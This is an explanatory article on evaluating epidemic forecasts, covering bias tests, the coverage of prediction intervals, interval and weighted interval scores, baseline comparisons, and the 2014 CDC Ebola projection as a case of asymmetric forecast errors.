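Researchers who have no archive of real forecasts can still look for bias with a rolling-origin test. They fit a model using only the data up to an earlier date, called the origin, and compare its projection with what happened next. Then they move the origin forward and repeat.

Mwenebitu and colleagues ran a test of this kind in their August preprint when they compared earlier fits with the July 14 total. Their growth curve was a Gompertz curve, which describes a cumulative total that rises quickly, slows down and levels off:

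total on day t = K × exp(−b × exp(−r × t))

K is the final size of the outbreak, and b and r set the timing and speed of the slowdown. The table gives the projections for July 14 from all four origins, and its last column is the log error divided by the number of days projected.

| Data up to | Days projected | Projected total | Reported total | Signed error | Relative error | Log error per day |
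|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 22 | 22 | 1,514 | 2,073 | −559 | −27.0% | −0.014 |
| June 27 | 17 | 1,620 | 2,073 | −453 | −21.9% | −0.015 |
| July 3 | 11 | 1,820 | 2,073 | −253 | −12.2% | −0.012 |
| July 8 | 6 | 1,956 | 2,073 | −117 | −5.6% | −0.010 |

All four projections were too low, and Mwenebitu and colleagues conclude that the curve systematically underestimated the outbreak. Errors were smaller at later origins mostly because the horizon was shorter. Between the first and last origins, the relative error fell by almost four-fifths, but the log error per day fell by only about a third.

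The four errors are also weak evidence of a systematic bias, because all four projections were checked against the same July 14 total. If that total had been unusually high, all four would have looked too low. On a plot by target date, the errors would form a single vertical column at July 14. A stronger test would project seven days ahead from each origin, so that each projection had its own target date.

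The July 14 total does not appear unusual. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) gives 2,124 confirmed cases for July 15, 51 more than the day before. That increase is close to the average of 48 a day over the preceding two weeks.

Later data provide a better test. The preprint's main Gompertz projection, fitted separately to data through July 14, gave 3,031 cases one month later, but WHO had already counted 4,665 by August 12. The projection was not issued in advance, since Mwenebitu and colleagues posted the preprint on August 18, but the fit did not use the later counts.

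Part of the increase came from the old cases that officials added on July 22, but these can't explain the whole shortfall. The curve projected 958 new cases in the month after July 14. Between July 30 and August 12 alone, after that correction, the confirmed total rose by 1,060.

The finding that this curve underestimated this outbreak therefore holds up, though more because of the August counts than the original test. A Gompertz curve assumes that proportional growth keeps slowing, so its forecasts are too low whenever growth slows less than the earlier data suggested. The finding does not extend to Ebola forecasts in general. The transmission model that Funk and colleagues tested in Sierra Leone held the transmission rate constant while actual transmission was falling, and it tended to overestimate.

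## How can an 80% prediction interval be tested?

A signed error shows how far the median was from the observed count, but not whether the forecaster was too sure of that median. Checking for overconfidence requires the prediction intervals and usually a long record of forecasts.

### Coverage and chance

The simplest test is to count how often the intervals contained the outcome:

coverage = number of outcomes inside their intervals ÷ number of forecasts

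In the eight-week example, coverage was 6 ÷ 8, or 75%, with one outcome above its interval (week 4) and one below (week 7).

If the forecaster is calibrated, coverage approaches 80% as the record grows. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, add that 10% of outcomes should fall above the interval and 10% below. If 18 of 100 outcomes fall above their intervals and 2 fall below, coverage is exactly 80%, but both ends of the intervals are probably too low.

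One miss refutes nothing. To judge a whole record, a checker can ask how often a calibrated forecaster would do as badly by chance. If the forecasts are independent, the probability of exactly k hits in n forecasts is:

probability = (number of ways to choose k from n) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(n − k)

For eight forecasts, this gives a 17% chance of eight hits and a 34% chance of seven. A calibrated forecaster would therefore get six or fewer about half the time, so the example gives no reason to doubt the intervals. With ten forecasts, the chance of five or fewer hits is about 3%. Such a result is fairly strong evidence against a single forecaster whom the checker picked in advance. But in a hub with 30 calibrated models, about one would do this badly by chance.

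Passing the test is weak evidence too. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve and vary one and a half times as much as the forecaster thinks. The forecaster's 80% intervals will then contain only about 61% of outcomes in the long run. But ten forecasts will produce five or fewer hits only about a third of the time, so this overconfident forecaster will usually pass.

The standard error gives a quick idea of how precise a coverage figure is:

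standard error of coverage = √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ n)

If 80% prediction intervals are calibrated and the forecasts are independent, the standard error of the observed coverage is 14 percentage points for eight forecasts, 4 for 100 and 2 for 400. With 100 forecasts, coverage will usually be between 72% and 88%.

When counts are small, an 80% interval can contain well over 80% of outcomes even if the forecast is correct, because cases come in whole numbers. Suppose a district averages two cases a week and the counts vary purely by chance (a Poisson distribution). The 10th percentile is 0 and the 90th is 4, but the range from 0 to 4 contains about 95% of outcomes, so coverage of 95% would not show that the forecaster was too cautious. Allen and colleagues' definition of calibration allows for this by requiring 80% to lie between the share of outcomes strictly inside the interval, here 72%, and the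 share inside it or at either end, here 95%.

### Weeks and places that move together

A hub may collect forecasts for 50 states every week, which looks like a quick way to build a long record. But if a new variant or a holiday surprises the forecaster in one state, it will probably do so in many others the same week. A standard approximation for the amount of independent information is:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

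If misses in different states have an average pairwise correlation of 0.2, one week's forecasts for 50 states are equivalent to about 4.6 independent forecasts. The standard error of that week's coverage is then about 19 percentage points, instead of the 6 it would be if the misses were independent.

In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) found some evidence that forecast performance was similar in neighboring states. Moran's I, their measure of this similarity, was 0.36 for the hub's ensemble. A value near 0 would mean no spatial pattern.

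If a forecaster's probabilities are right every week, and each week's count arrives before the next one-week forecast, an 80% interval has a one in five chance of missing, regardless of what happened the week before. Clustered misses are therefore evidence against the forecaster, even if the total number of misses is about right. They also make long-run coverage harder to estimate, because several misses in one surge may share a cause.

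For these reasons, *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* advises against formal tests of calibration in most applied work. It suggests averaging each model's scores over all forecasts made on the same date before comparing two models. A checker can similarly calculate coverage across all places for each week, then see how much it varies from week to week.

### How good coverage can hide bad intervals

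Forecasts can reach 100% coverage if their intervals are wide enough, such as zero to a million admissions every week. *Deep Generative Spatiotemporal Engression for Probabilistic Forecasting of Epidemics* (2026) describes a model with a milder form of this problem. Its 95% intervals contained every outcome in a Belgian dataset because they were extremely wide.

Even coverage of exactly 80% does not show that a forecaster knows anything about the epidemic. A forecaster could achieve it by giving a range of zero to a million in four weeks out of five and an impossible range in the fifth.

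More realistically, intervals may be too wide in quiet weeks and too narrow during fast growth. Suppose they contain the observed value in 38 of 40 quiet weeks but only 10 of 20 weeks of fast growth. Overall coverage is 48 ÷ 60, or 80%, but a hospital manager who relies on the intervals during a surge will find them wrong half the time.

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes an imaginary forecaster who assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. The first student's forecasts are always half a standard deviation too high, and the second's are too low by the same amount. The third's are centered correctly but 30% too wide. Their 80% intervals would contain about 75%, 75% and 90% of outcomes. The average is almost exactly 80%, so the combined record looks calibrated even though every forecast is wrong.

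The usual remedy is to calculate coverage separately for different groups of forecasts, such as those for one region, one season or one range of interval widths. The checker should form these groups using only information available on the forecast date. If the groups depend on what happened later, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will seem to fail in some of them. For example, its intervals will miss more often than usual in weeks when cases jumped unexpectedly, because the checker selected those weeks for their surprising outcomes.

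Lopez and colleagues report that coverage was highest when cases were at a low point and mostly lower in other phases. They assigned each target week to a phase using an estimate of transmission in that same week, which nobody had on the forecast date. Some of the difference in coverage could therefore appear even with ideal forecasts. The way they assigned phases probably doesn't explain the worst periods, when fewer than half the outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals.

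Dividing the record also leaves fewer forecasts in each group. Allen and colleagues developed a method that tests for miscalibration across the whole range of intervals without fixed groups, but they say it typically needs an effective sample of at least 500 forecasts. At one forecast a week for one region, collecting that many would take almost ten years.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Gneiting and colleagues propose that forecasters make their distributions as sharp, meaning as narrow, as they can while staying calibrated. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a checker can measure it before any outcome arrives. However, a narrow interval is an advantage only if it contains the outcome often enough.

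### Comparing 50%, 80% and 95% intervals

The seven percentiles that the COVID-19 hub requested for case forecasts define 50%, 80% and 95% intervals. The table shows how much evidence is needed to test each interval. Assuming independent forecasts, its last two columns give the shortest run of hits, and the smallest number of misses in ten forecasts, that a calibrated forecaster would produce less than 5% of the time.

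| Interval | Expected misses in 100 forecasts | Hits in a row that suggest it is too wide | Misses in ten that suggest it is too narrow or misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 9 |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 5 |
| 95% | 5 | 59 | 3 |

The 50% interval tests the middle of the forecast distribution. If it is too wide, a checker can notice quickly, because five hits in a row would be unusual for a correct interval. The 95% interval tests how well the forecaster anticipated rare, large surprises. Three misses in ten cast doubt on it, but a checker would need more than a year of weekly hits without a miss before suspecting that it was too wide.

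The 80% level is a reasonable compromise for a record of a few dozen weeks. It produces enough misses to estimate coverage, and its ends are far enough from the median to matter for planning. But good coverage at 80% doesn't guarantee good coverage at 95%, because a forecaster may judge ordinary weeks well and still underestimate how much a new variant can raise the count.

If a forecast gives more percentiles, a checker can examine the whole distribution by recording which tenth of it each outcome fell in. Over a long record, each tenth should contain about 10% of the outcomes. Too many outcomes in the outermost tenths mean that the forecasts are too narrow, and too many in the middle mean that they are too wide. Counts that rise or fall steadily from the lowest tenth to the highest suggest bias. The three students would pass this check too, because their errors also cancel here.

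### The interval score

To compare two forecasters, a checker needs a single number that accounts for both the width of the intervals and the misses. The interval score does this. At the 80% level:

interval score = width + 10 × distance from the outcome to the interval

The interval score for an 80% interval is its width plus 10 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. That distance is zero when the outcome is inside, and lower scores are better. The multiplier is 2 ÷ 0.2, where 0.2 is the probability the forecaster gives to outcomes outside the interval. It is 4 for a 50% interval and 40 for a 95% interval, so missing by the same distance adds more to the score when the forecaster claimed to be more certain.

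| Target week | Observed | 80% interval | Width | Distance of miss | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70–115 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| 2 | 140 | 90–150 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | 200 | 125–205 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 4 | 280 | 180–270 | 90 | 10 | 190 |
| 5 | 340 | 255–425 | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| 6 | 350 | 320–525 | 205 | 0 | 205 |
| 7 | 300 | 310–490 | 180 | 10 | 280 |
| 8 | 240 | 200–335 | 135 | 0 | 135 |

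The average score is about 146, of which 121 comes from width and 25 from the two misses. An interval of 0 to 1,000 would have contained every outcome, but its score would have been 1,000 every week.

The trade-off is closer for small changes in width. Moving both ends of every interval outward by 10 admissions would have eliminated both misses and lowered the average score to 141. Moving them by 20 would have raised it to 161. This calculation uses hindsight, and eight weeks are too few to conclude that the forecaster should widen the intervals in future.

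A simulation by Allen and colleagues shows how the score can distinguish between forecasters with similar coverage. They drew 1,000 outcomes from bell curves whose centers kept changing and scored 90% intervals from several imaginary forecasters. The table includes three of these forecasters.

| Forecaster | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the center each time | 88% | 3.29 | 4.23 |
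| Ignores the center and always gives the same interval | 91% | 4.65 | 5.92 |
| Knows the center but shifts the forecast up or down at random | 73% | 3.29 | 6.55 |

The forecaster who always gives the same interval is about as well calibrated as the one who knows the center, but scores worse because the intervals are 41% wider. The third forecaster's intervals are as narrow as those of the best-scoring forecaster, but the penalties for misses are large enough to make the third score the worst.

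### Proper scores

Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters get the best score they can expect by stating what they believe. The interval score is proper, and a short calculation shows why.

Suppose a forecaster is considering an upper end of 200 admissions but believes there is a 15% chance that the count will be higher. Raising the end to 201 adds 1 to the width but reduces the penalty by 10 if the count is higher, an average reduction of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. This exceeds the added width, so the change is worthwhile. Raising the end further stays worthwhile until the chance of a higher count falls to 10%, which happens at the forecaster's 90th percentile. The same reasoning puts the lower end at the 10th percentile.

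Coverage is not a proper score, because forecasters rewarded for the highest coverage would win by making their intervals enormous. Until its 2018–19 season, FluSight used a score with a less obvious problem, which also gave credit for probability placed on values near the outcome. According to *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021), this score was meant to measure accuracy of practical significance, but it was improper. A forecaster could improve their expected score by concentrating more probability in the middle of the distribution than they believed was right.

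A proper score is not necessarily relevant to every decision. *When are predictions useful?* (Marshall, Parker and Gardner, 2024) proposes a score from 0 to 1 based on the largest error the user can tolerate. For a hospital, this limit might be the number of beds that staff can add or remove before the target date, and a forecast with a larger error counts as useless. A hospital manager may find this score easier to interpret than an interval score. However, Marshall and colleagues warn that it is not proper, and they recommend it for reviewing past forecasts, not for ranking competitors.

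### The weighted interval score

The interval score uses only two percentiles of the forecast and is the same for every outcome inside the interval. In week 3 of the example, the count of 200 was only 5 below the upper end, but a count equal to the median would have received the same score. The weighted interval score (WIS) also uses the median and can include intervals at several levels.

For K intervals, each leaving a probability α outside, Bracher and colleagues give the formula:

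WIS = [½ × |observed − median| + sum of (α ÷ 2 × interval score)] ÷ (K + ½)

The hubs usually use 11 intervals for targets with 23 percentiles. In the example there is only one, with α = 0.2, so the formula becomes:

WIS = (0.5 × absolute error of the median + 0.1 × interval score) ÷ 1.5

In week 4, the median was 50 too low and the interval score was 190. The WIS is (25 + 19) ÷ 1.5, or about 29. The average WIS over all eight weeks is 22 admissions. The WIS is in the same units as the data, and it equals the absolute error for a forecast with no uncertainty.

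The WIS divides into spread, underprediction and overprediction. Spread comes from the widths of the intervals. Underprediction includes the error of any median below the outcome and the penalty for any outcome above an interval, while overprediction includes the opposite errors. The interval formula can be confusing because an outcome below the interval counts as overprediction. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* labels the penalties this way, which matches the convention that a positive signed error is an overestimate.

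In the example, the average of 22 consists of 8.0 for spread, 6.5 for underprediction and 7.5 for overprediction. Unlike signed errors, underprediction and overprediction can't cancel each other, but their averages still don't show the order of the errors. A difference between the two doesn't prove bias, because *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* notes that even a well-calibrated forecast can have unequal amounts of each.

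Bracher and colleagues compared one-week forecasts from two FluSight models, SARIMA and KCDE, in the 2016–17 season. SARIMA's 80% intervals contained 88% of outcomes, and KCDE's contained all of them. Someone checking only coverage would have preferred SARIMA, because its coverage was closer to 80%, but KCDE had the better average WIS, at 0.25 percentage points compared with 0.35. The two models' intervals were about equally wide on average, so KCDE's advantage came from smaller penalties.

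Other proper scores can rank forecasts differently from the WIS. The logarithmic score uses only the probability the forecaster gave to the exact outcome. Bracher and colleagues illustrate the difference with two forecasts and an outcome of 190. F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The logarithmic score is slightly better for F, because its wider distribution gave 190 a little more probability. The WIS is better for G, at 88 compared with 104 for F, because G's percentiles were closer to the outcome.

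Bracher and colleagues argue that G would have been more useful if the forecasts were about hospital beds. Its 95th percentile was 128 beds, compared with 118 for F, so a manager planning for a bad week would have been less unprepared. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, however, suggests that the logarithmic score may suit bed planning because it penalizes overconfidence more heavily. Most hub forecasts give only a handful of percentiles, so nobody can calculate their logarithmic score without guessing the rest of the distribution.

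### Large counts and large scores

Whether a WIS of 22 admissions is good depends on the size of the counts and the uncertainty of the outcome. If all the counts and forecasts in the example were ten times as large, the WIS would be 220. Even a perfect forecaster's score is higher when the outcome is more uncertain. Bosse and colleagues (2023) show that when outcomes follow a bell curve, a perfect forecaster's expected score is about 0.56 times the standard deviation. They derive this for the continuous ranked probability score, which the WIS approximates.

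An average over many places therefore depends mostly on the largest ones, and an average over a season depends mostly on the weeks around the peak. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* usually left national forecasts out of its summaries for this reason.

Bracher and colleagues defend the extra weight on large counts, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. Bosse and colleagues reply that the resulting averages give little weight to whether forecasters predicted a new rise while counts were still low. They recommend also calculating the score on logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes, which keeps it proper. It seems best to report the score on both scales.

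### Comparison with a baseline

Dividing a model's average score by a baseline's average over the same weeks and places removes much of the dependence on scale:

relative score = model's average score ÷ baseline's average score

A value of 0.8 means the model's average score was 20% lower (better) than the baseline's. Values above 1 mean the model did worse than the baseline.

The result depends on the baseline's intervals as well as its median. Suppose the example's baseline uses the latest count as its median, with an interval that extends a fixed distance on either side. The forecaster's average interval score for weeks 2 to 8 is 160.

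| Baseline's interval | Baseline's average interval score | Relative interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Latest count ± 50 | 186 | 0.86 |
| Latest count ± 75 | 157 | 1.02 |
| Latest count ± 100 | 200 | 0.80 |

The forecaster's intervals were slightly worse than those of the ±75 baseline, which made no attempt to predict change. The forecaster's medians were better, with an average absolute error of 41 compared with 51, so the relative WIS is 0.88. In a real example, Lopez and colleagues found that their baseline outperformed most teams when cases were rising or falling, although it always predicted a flat trend, because its intervals were wider.

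Researchers also use different baselines. In *EpiFlow*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested whether virus levels in wastewater improve forecasts of hospital admissions in Virginia. Their baseline was ARIMA, a standard statistical model that extrapolates from past admissions. A relative score of 0.9 against ARIMA is therefore not comparable with 0.9 against a baseline that repeats the last observed value.

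A model can have a good relative score and still be poorly calibrated. In *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, Rama, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a neural network trained to follow the equations of a transmission model with a conventional version of the same model. Both forecast simulated epidemics one to four weeks ahead. In the slower epidemic, the network's 90% intervals contained 55% of outcomes and the conventional model's contained 100%. Yet both had excellent relative interval scores at the 80% level, 0.22 for the network and 0.19 for the conventional model. The simulated data came from equations like those in the models, which made the baseline unusually easy to beat. Both methods did worse than the baseline on deaths from London's first COVID-19 wave.

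Missing forecasts can also distort the comparison. If the forecaster in the example had skipped weeks 6 and 7, the average WIS would have fallen from 22 to 16 with no gain in skill. Hubs commonly deal with this by comparing models in pairs. For each pair, the evaluator divides one model's average score by the other's, using only the forecasts that both made. The evaluator takes the geometric mean of all the ratios involving a model and divides it by the same figure for the baseline. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* recommends including only models that made at least half of the forecasts, because any two such models are likely to have some forecasts in common.

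## Why should underestimates and overestimates be read differently?

The interval score penalizes a miss of 10 admissions equally, whether the outcome was above the interval or below it, but the two misses often have different causes and consequences. Forecasts tend to be too low at some stages of an epidemic and too high at others, and reporting problems can look like either error. A warning can also lead people to prevent what it predicted. For a hospital, having too few beds is usually more harmful than having too many.

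### Growth and decline

Suppose a region reports 100 cases this week, and cases are doubling every nine days. In seven days they grow by a factor of 2^(7/9), or 1.71, so next week's count is 171. A forecast of no change gives 100, which is 71 cases, or 42%, too low. If the count later falls from 171 to 100 in a week, halving every nine days, the same rule gives 171, which is 71 cases, or 71%, too high. The forecaster made the same mistake both times, and the log errors are the same size (−0.54 and +0.54), but the second forecast looks much worse in percentage terms.

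Underestimates during growth and overestimates after a peak can therefore come from a single fault, slow response to change. To test for it, a checker can average the log errors separately for weeks of growth and weeks of decline:

general bias = (average in decline + average in growth) ÷ 2

phase effect = (average in decline − average in growth) ÷ 2

In the eight-week example, the average log error was −0.16 in weeks 2 to 5, when admissions were growing, and +0.16 in weeks 7 and 8, when they were falling. These averages leave out week 1, which has no earlier count, and week 6, when admissions barely changed. The general bias is almost zero, and the phase effect is 0.16. On this small record, the forecaster was slow to respond but did not otherwise tend to guess high or low.

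Forecasters who extend the latest growth rate also respond slowly, but their overestimates begin when growth slows, which happens before the peak. Admissions in the example grew by 40% in week 4. Someone who expected another 40% would have forecast 392 for week 5, which is 52 too high, even though admissions were still rising.

*SPATIALEPIBENCH* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) tested 14 forecasting methods, most of them neural networks, on 11 sets of past surveillance data. On average, the methods strongly underestimated during outbreaks and slightly overestimated at other times. In one Missouri outbreak, several methods predicted only small increases, and others detected the outbreak only near its end.

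Part of this difference may come from hindsight, because the outbreak periods were identified from the complete data series. But hindsight probably doesn't explain all of it, because almost none of the methods beat a forecast of no change during outbreaks. A method that recognized sustained growth should have done so easily.

### Counts that mislead in one direction

A checker should look for reporting delays and backlogs before blaming the forecaster, because late reports make a sound forecast look too high and a cleared backlog makes it look too low.

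A shortage of beds can also keep a count low. *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases* (Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues, 2014) describes this in Montserrado County, Liberia, which includes the capital, Monrovia. Ebola treatment units there turned patients away while cases were rising in August and September 2014, so the number of beds capped the number of admissions. A correct forecast of how many people needed admission would have looked too high, even after late reports had arrived.

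### The projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases

A forecast can also help prompt actions that make it wrong. The standard example is a CDC projection from the same epidemic. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) projected about 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by January 20, 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for underreporting, assuming no additional interventions and no changes in community behavior. *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015* (Sheridan, 2014) reported the figures on September 23 as a worst-case scenario.

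Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 2,914 cases by the end of August. Reaching 550,000 by January 20, 142 days later, required about 7.6 doublings, or one every 19 days. If each doubling had taken 25 days, the total would have been about 150,000. The model had done well over a shorter period. Its estimates for 11 to 16 days after the last data were 9% too high for Liberia and 7% too low for Sierra Leone, although these were cumulative totals, which hide errors in new cases. Meltzer and colleagues acknowledged that it might be better to limit projections to about three months, but the January 20 projection extended almost five months past their last data.

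The correction for underreporting was also uncertain. It multiplied reported cases by 2.5, a factor based on comparing the model's estimate of beds in use on one day with experts' estimate of the actual number. By January, CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) gave lower factors, 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone.

The whole West African epidemic, including Guinea, ended with 28,610 reported cases. Butler (2014), in *Models overestimate Ebola cases*, had already noted in early November that new cases in Liberia seemed to be leveling off, which raised questions about the models' usefulness. Rivers (2014), in *Ebola*, replied that this criticism misrepresented the models' aims. She argued that the models had helped to inspire the international response, and that case counts below the modeled baseline were early signs that the response was working.

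CDC made this defense when the projection came out. Its *Questions and Answers* (2014) called the estimates "a warning and a call to action". Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" once countries carried out their planned response. Meltzer later told Popular Science, "We knew, or we very much hoped that we would be wrong."

A low count doesn't refute a projection whose assumptions didn't hold, but that defense can excuse any overestimate. If cases had reached the projected 550,000, the model would have looked accurate. When they didn't, its defenders could credit the response, even if the model was simply wrong about growth. Distinguishing an effective response from a model that exaggerated growth requires evidence other than the low count.

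### Did the warning work, or was the model wrong?

Timing is one kind of evidence, because a warning can't have caused a decline that began before its release. Sharma, Heijenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence for a Decrease in Transmission of Ebola Virus*, found that weekly cases in Liberia's Lofa County peaked at 153 in the week ending August 16, more than five weeks before CDC released the projection on September 23. In Montserrado County, which had about half of Liberia's cases, the number of bodies collected peaked in the week of September 15. People who died that week had caught the virus earlier, so transmission there was probably already slowing when the projection came out.

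The response on the ground may still deserve much of the credit. Funk, Ciglenecki and colleagues (2017) found in *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* that transmission in Lofa declined from early August, as the local treatment center expanded. They estimate that isolation reduced onward transmission from people who sought care by 62%. In Monrovia, two treatment units opened in mid-August, and *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* notes that large-scale isolation and the prompt removal of bodies came before the documented fall in cases. This is evidence that treatment and safe burials worked, but it doesn't show that the projection led to them.

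Frieden and Damon, who helped to lead CDC's response, write in *Ebola in West Africa* (2015) that the model was "key to increasing the speed and scale" of US and global efforts. The United States and international organizations had already announced major commitments when the report appeared, but the model may still have had this effect, especially if officials saw the results before publication. Dated records of decisions that officials made because of the projection would be better evidence than the recollections of the agency that produced it.

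*Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) shows that Ebola mostly grew more slowly than exponentially within individual districts. This was true even before any large-scale intervention in Guéckédou, Guinea, where the epidemic probably began. The finding points to an error in the model, though one that was hard to see at the time because the pattern did not show in national totals and the district data became public only in November 2014.

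Some of that early slowdown may have come from people changing their behavior after seeing others fall ill. According to a letter to *Nature*, reproduced by the Ebola Communication Network, models that leave out such reactions may overestimate outbreaks. People react to the epidemic whether or not anyone publishes a forecast, so forecasters can reasonably be expected to allow for this.

A third test is to rerun the model with the interventions that actually took place. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, did something close to this for Liberia. The original model projected about 23,000 reported cases by October 31 without further intervention, and the country reported 6,525. They fitted the model to the later data and then removed all treatment units and community care from September 23 onward, which added 9,097 cases, for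 a total of about 15,300.

By the model's estimate, care after September 23 explains only a little over half of the gap between 23,000 and 6,525. Some of the rest may be due to earlier changes, such as those in Lofa, or to exaggerated growth in the original model. The test is also partly circular, because Washington and Meltzer chose the share of patients in each kind of care to make the model match the reported cases, rather than measuring it. Independent records of admissions and burials would have made the test stronger, as would comparing similar districts that received help at different times.

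Other forecasts had the same problem. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review by Chretien and colleagues, found that 18 of 22 forecasts that assumed no additional response were too high. Methods that restrained projected growth had about 90% less average percentage error. This doesn't show why the epidemic slowed, because restraining projected growth improves a forecast whether the epidemic slows by itself or because of the response.

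My reading of this evidence would be too confident if it assigned exact shares, but both explanations seem to be partly right.

 The response almost certainly prevented many cases, and the model probably also exaggerated growth.

The warning is a much weaker excuse for an overestimate one week ahead, because the incubation period alone averaged about six days in CDC's model. A forecaster who attributes such an overestimate to the warning should be able to show that behavior or reporting changed within days.

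### Unequal costs

Even when an underestimate and an overestimate have the same cause, they can have very different consequences. Suppose every admission needs one bed, and a hospital manager is deciding whether to prepare one more. If admissions exceed the beds already prepared, the extra bed prevents a shortage. Otherwise it goes unused. With p as the probability that admissions exceed the prepared beds:

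expected saving = p × shortage cost

expected waste = (1 − p) × surplus cost

The manager should keep adding beds until the two are equal, which happens when p = surplus cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost). The probability that the beds suffice is then 1 − p, so the manager should prepare for this percentile of the forecast:

percentile = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost)

If a missing bed costs four times as much as an unused one, the number of beds that minimizes expected cost is the 80th percentile of the forecast, since 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. The top of an 80% prediction interval is the 90th percentile, which is the right choice if a missing bed costs nine times as much. The median is right only if the two costs are equal.

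The table applies three policies to the eight-week example. The forecasts don't include an 80th percentile, so the table uses an estimate based on the assumption that the upper half of each distribution follows a bell curve on the log scale. For week 7, the estimated 80th percentile is 449 beds, compared with a median of 380 and a 90th percentile of 490.

| Beds prepared each week | Total shortage | Total surplus | Cost at 1 to 1 | Cost at 4 to 1 | Cost at 9 to 1 |
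|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 135 | 160 | 295 | 700 | 1,375 |
| 80th percentile | 39 | 404 | 443 | 560 | 755 |
| 90th percentile | 10 | 575 | 585 | 615 | 665 |

In each cost column, the policy the formula recommends has the lowest cost, though with only eight weeks this is partly luck. At 4 to 1, the best policy left beds unused in five of the eight weeks. Comparing the beds prepared with the admissions would show frequent overestimates, even though the plan was sensible.

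The formula assumes that each additional missing or unused bed does as much harm as the last, and that the forecast percentiles are calibrated. If the intervals are too narrow, the stated 80th percentile will be too low. The formula also assumes that preparing doesn't change demand, which is true of hospital beds but not of vaccines.

A different rule applies when supplies are fixed and officials must divide them among regions. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, show that officials minimize expected unmet need by making the probability of a shortage as equal as possible across regions. They then score a forecast by the unmet need that a perfectly informed planner could have avoided.

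In one example, the forecasts of need for two places follow exponential distributions, which have long upper tails, with means of 1 and 4 units. With 10 units available, the best division is 2 and 8, which leaves each place with about a 14% chance of a shortage. If the actual needs are 1 and 10, the second place is short by 2 units. Perfect knowledge would still have left a shortage of 1 unit, so the score is the difference, 1.

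Overestimating by the same factor everywhere can be harmless when dividing a fixed supply, because doubling every forecast leads to the same division and the same score. The same overestimate would be expensive for someone deciding how much to buy. When Gerding and colleagues applied their score to forecasts of US COVID-19 admissions around the Omicron wave, the models' ranking sometimes differed substantially from their ranking by WIS.

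### Should forecasters aim high?

If shortages are worse than surpluses, a forecaster might consider raising the reported median. The argument is that many officials read only one number and plan for it, so an honestly reported median would leave them short about half the time. Stating the uncertainty may not help. Ben Bolker, a mathematician and biologist at McMaster University, told the journalist Paula Park that if modelers had expressed great uncertainty about Ebola, policymakers might have decided they "didn't know enough to make it worth acting". Chowell and colleagues criticize the early Ebola models but still think the models' dire estimates were probably the catalyst for a strong international response.

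The argument against shading a forecast is that people use it for different decisions. A hospital may prefer a forecast that is too high, but a team planning a vaccine trial needs enough cases to get an answer, and an overestimate could lead it to choose a place where the trial fails. No single adjustment suits both, and neither user can undo an adjustment without knowing its size.

Users may also adjust a forecast that the forecaster has already adjusted. Suppose a forecaster publishes the 80th percentile as the median and shifts the rest of the distribution up to match. A hospital manager for whom shortages are 4 times as costly as surpluses then prepares for the 80th percentile of the published forecast. If the distribution follows a bell curve on the log scale, this is about the 95th percentile of the original forecast, a level that would make sense only if shortages were about 20 times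 as costly.

Shading also makes the forecaster's record harder to interpret, because a checker can't tell deliberate caution from a faulty model. Officials who notice repeated overestimates may start to discount the forecasts, including the one that matters most. Bolker himself thinks more accurate forecasts would be better overall.

It therefore seems best to leave the median unadjusted and publish enough percentiles for users to weigh underestimates and overestimates for themselves. If officials need one number for planning, the forecaster can publish it separately, with a label such as "beds to prepare if a shortage is four times as bad as a surplus". This lets the forecaster emphasize the danger without changing the probabilities.

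### What scoring on a log scale changes

Log errors don't reflect that underestimates and overestimates are not equally serious for the hospital manager, but they are better than count errors for judging how well forecasters anticipated growth and decline.

Errors in counts are lopsided for that purpose. If two forecasters start from the same correct count and misjudge the growth rate by the same amount in opposite directions, Bosse and colleagues show that:

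count error of the low forecast ÷ count error of the high forecast = exp(−growth-rate error × horizon)

The ratio is always below 1, so the forecaster who overestimated growth gets the larger error.

The log scale also changes how much each week contributes to the total error. In the eight-week example, the overestimates in weeks 6 to 8 make up 54% of the total absolute error in counts but only 39% in logs. Bosse and colleagues found that switching to the log scale also changed the ranking of models in the European COVID-19 hub's data.

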